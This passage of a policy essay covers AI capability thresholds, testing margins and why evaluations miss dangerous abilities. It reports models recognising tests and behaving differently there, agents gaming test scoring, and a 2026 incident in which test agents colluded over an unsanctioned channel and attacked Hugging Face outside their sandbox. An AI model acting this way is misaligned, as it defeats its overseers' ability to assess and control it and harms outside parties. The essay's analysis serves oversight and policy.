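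Because ability keeps rising between tests, Anthropic added a safety margin so that its tests would give a warning before a model reached the level of real concern. The margin has to be wider than the interval between tests. Suppose a model is tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the danger begins at 100, in arbitrary units. If the warning level is 33, a model at 32 passes, and the next test, at 128, comes too late. Lowering the warning level to 17 means that the last test a model can pass is at 16 and the next comes at 64, while there is still time to act.

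This is a sensible use of effective compute, because it determines only when to test a model, and the test is used to judge what the model can do. It works best when ability rises smoothly. If an ability goes from absent to reliable within a single fourfold step, as some have done in past models, a margin expressed in compute gives little or no warning.

Effective compute is also hard to measure for this purpose because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer must first choose which measure of performance to compare. Prediction error is easy to measure and changes smoothly, but it may be a poor indicator of danger. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant, but they can change abruptly, and a developer can influence them by its choice of tests. The calendar rule is cruder but has neither problem, and it also catches improvements that use hardly any compute.

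### Why a test can miss a crossing

Success on a test shows that a model has an ability, but failure may mean only that the tester didn't find the right approach. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the result a great deal, and software that lets a model plan and use tools can change it more. Users have more time than testers and far outnumber them, so they may find abilities that testers missed.

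Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. An invented example shows how much this can hide. A tester runs a model 1,000 times to see whether it ignores its instructions. The model recognises 900 of these runs as tests and behaves perfectly in them. In the other 100, it misbehaves 1 per cent of the time. The chance that the tester sees no misbehaviour at all is

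0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the model then runs a million times in real use and never identifies a run as a test, it will misbehave about 10,000 times. More test runs would help somewhat, but making the tests look like ordinary work would help far more.

Testers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR could not have determined whether the model had crossed a threshold set at a 40-hour working week. Anthropic's old checkpoint of two to eight hours fell within the range that METR could measure, but the best models had largely passed it by early 2026.

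Some companies have responded by adding safeguards before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several released models with additional protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This approach is right when a missed crossing could be catastrophic, but it makes the threshold less definite. Whether a developer can rule something out depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model, so two companies with equally able models could reach opposite conclusions.

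### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soares describes it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation, and OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. The agents were taking part in a test of their cyber abilities, as in AISI's incident that month. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned channel, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test scored them.

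The companies don't publish how much compute their models use, but a leading model of 2026 very probably exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and perhaps 10²⁶. If so, the legal thresholds would have singled out OpenAI's models for closer scrutiny before the attack, as a first filter is meant to do. They would have given little warning of the attack itself, because the European threshold also covers a large and growing number of models that have not carried out attacks. Europe's power to impose fines also took effect only after the attack.

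OpenAI's framework came closer to covering the danger, because cybersecurity was one of its tracked categories. A high rating in that category would have shown that a model could carry out an attack, but no cyber level measures how likely a model is to attack a target outside its test, as these agents did. The closest categories in the April 2025 framework were long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. OpenAI had classed both as subjects for research, without levels that would trigger new precautions.

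A better-chosen level of autonomy might not have helped much either. The attack involved hundreds of agents acting together, while companies usually set thresholds for a single model. It also happened during testing, when a company is still finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Safeguards that begin only after a model fails its tests can't protect anyone during those tests. For models near the frontier, a developer would need to assume from the start that the model has the dangerous ability and secure the tests accordingly, regardless of the threshold.

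Some of the proposals that followed would be useful even if every estimate of the dangerous level turned out to be wrong. American lawmakers have suggested requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, and Fiefia's proposal in Utah would make companies report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Lawmakers would still have to decide which developers such rules apply to, and the FRONTIER Act again uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to do so.
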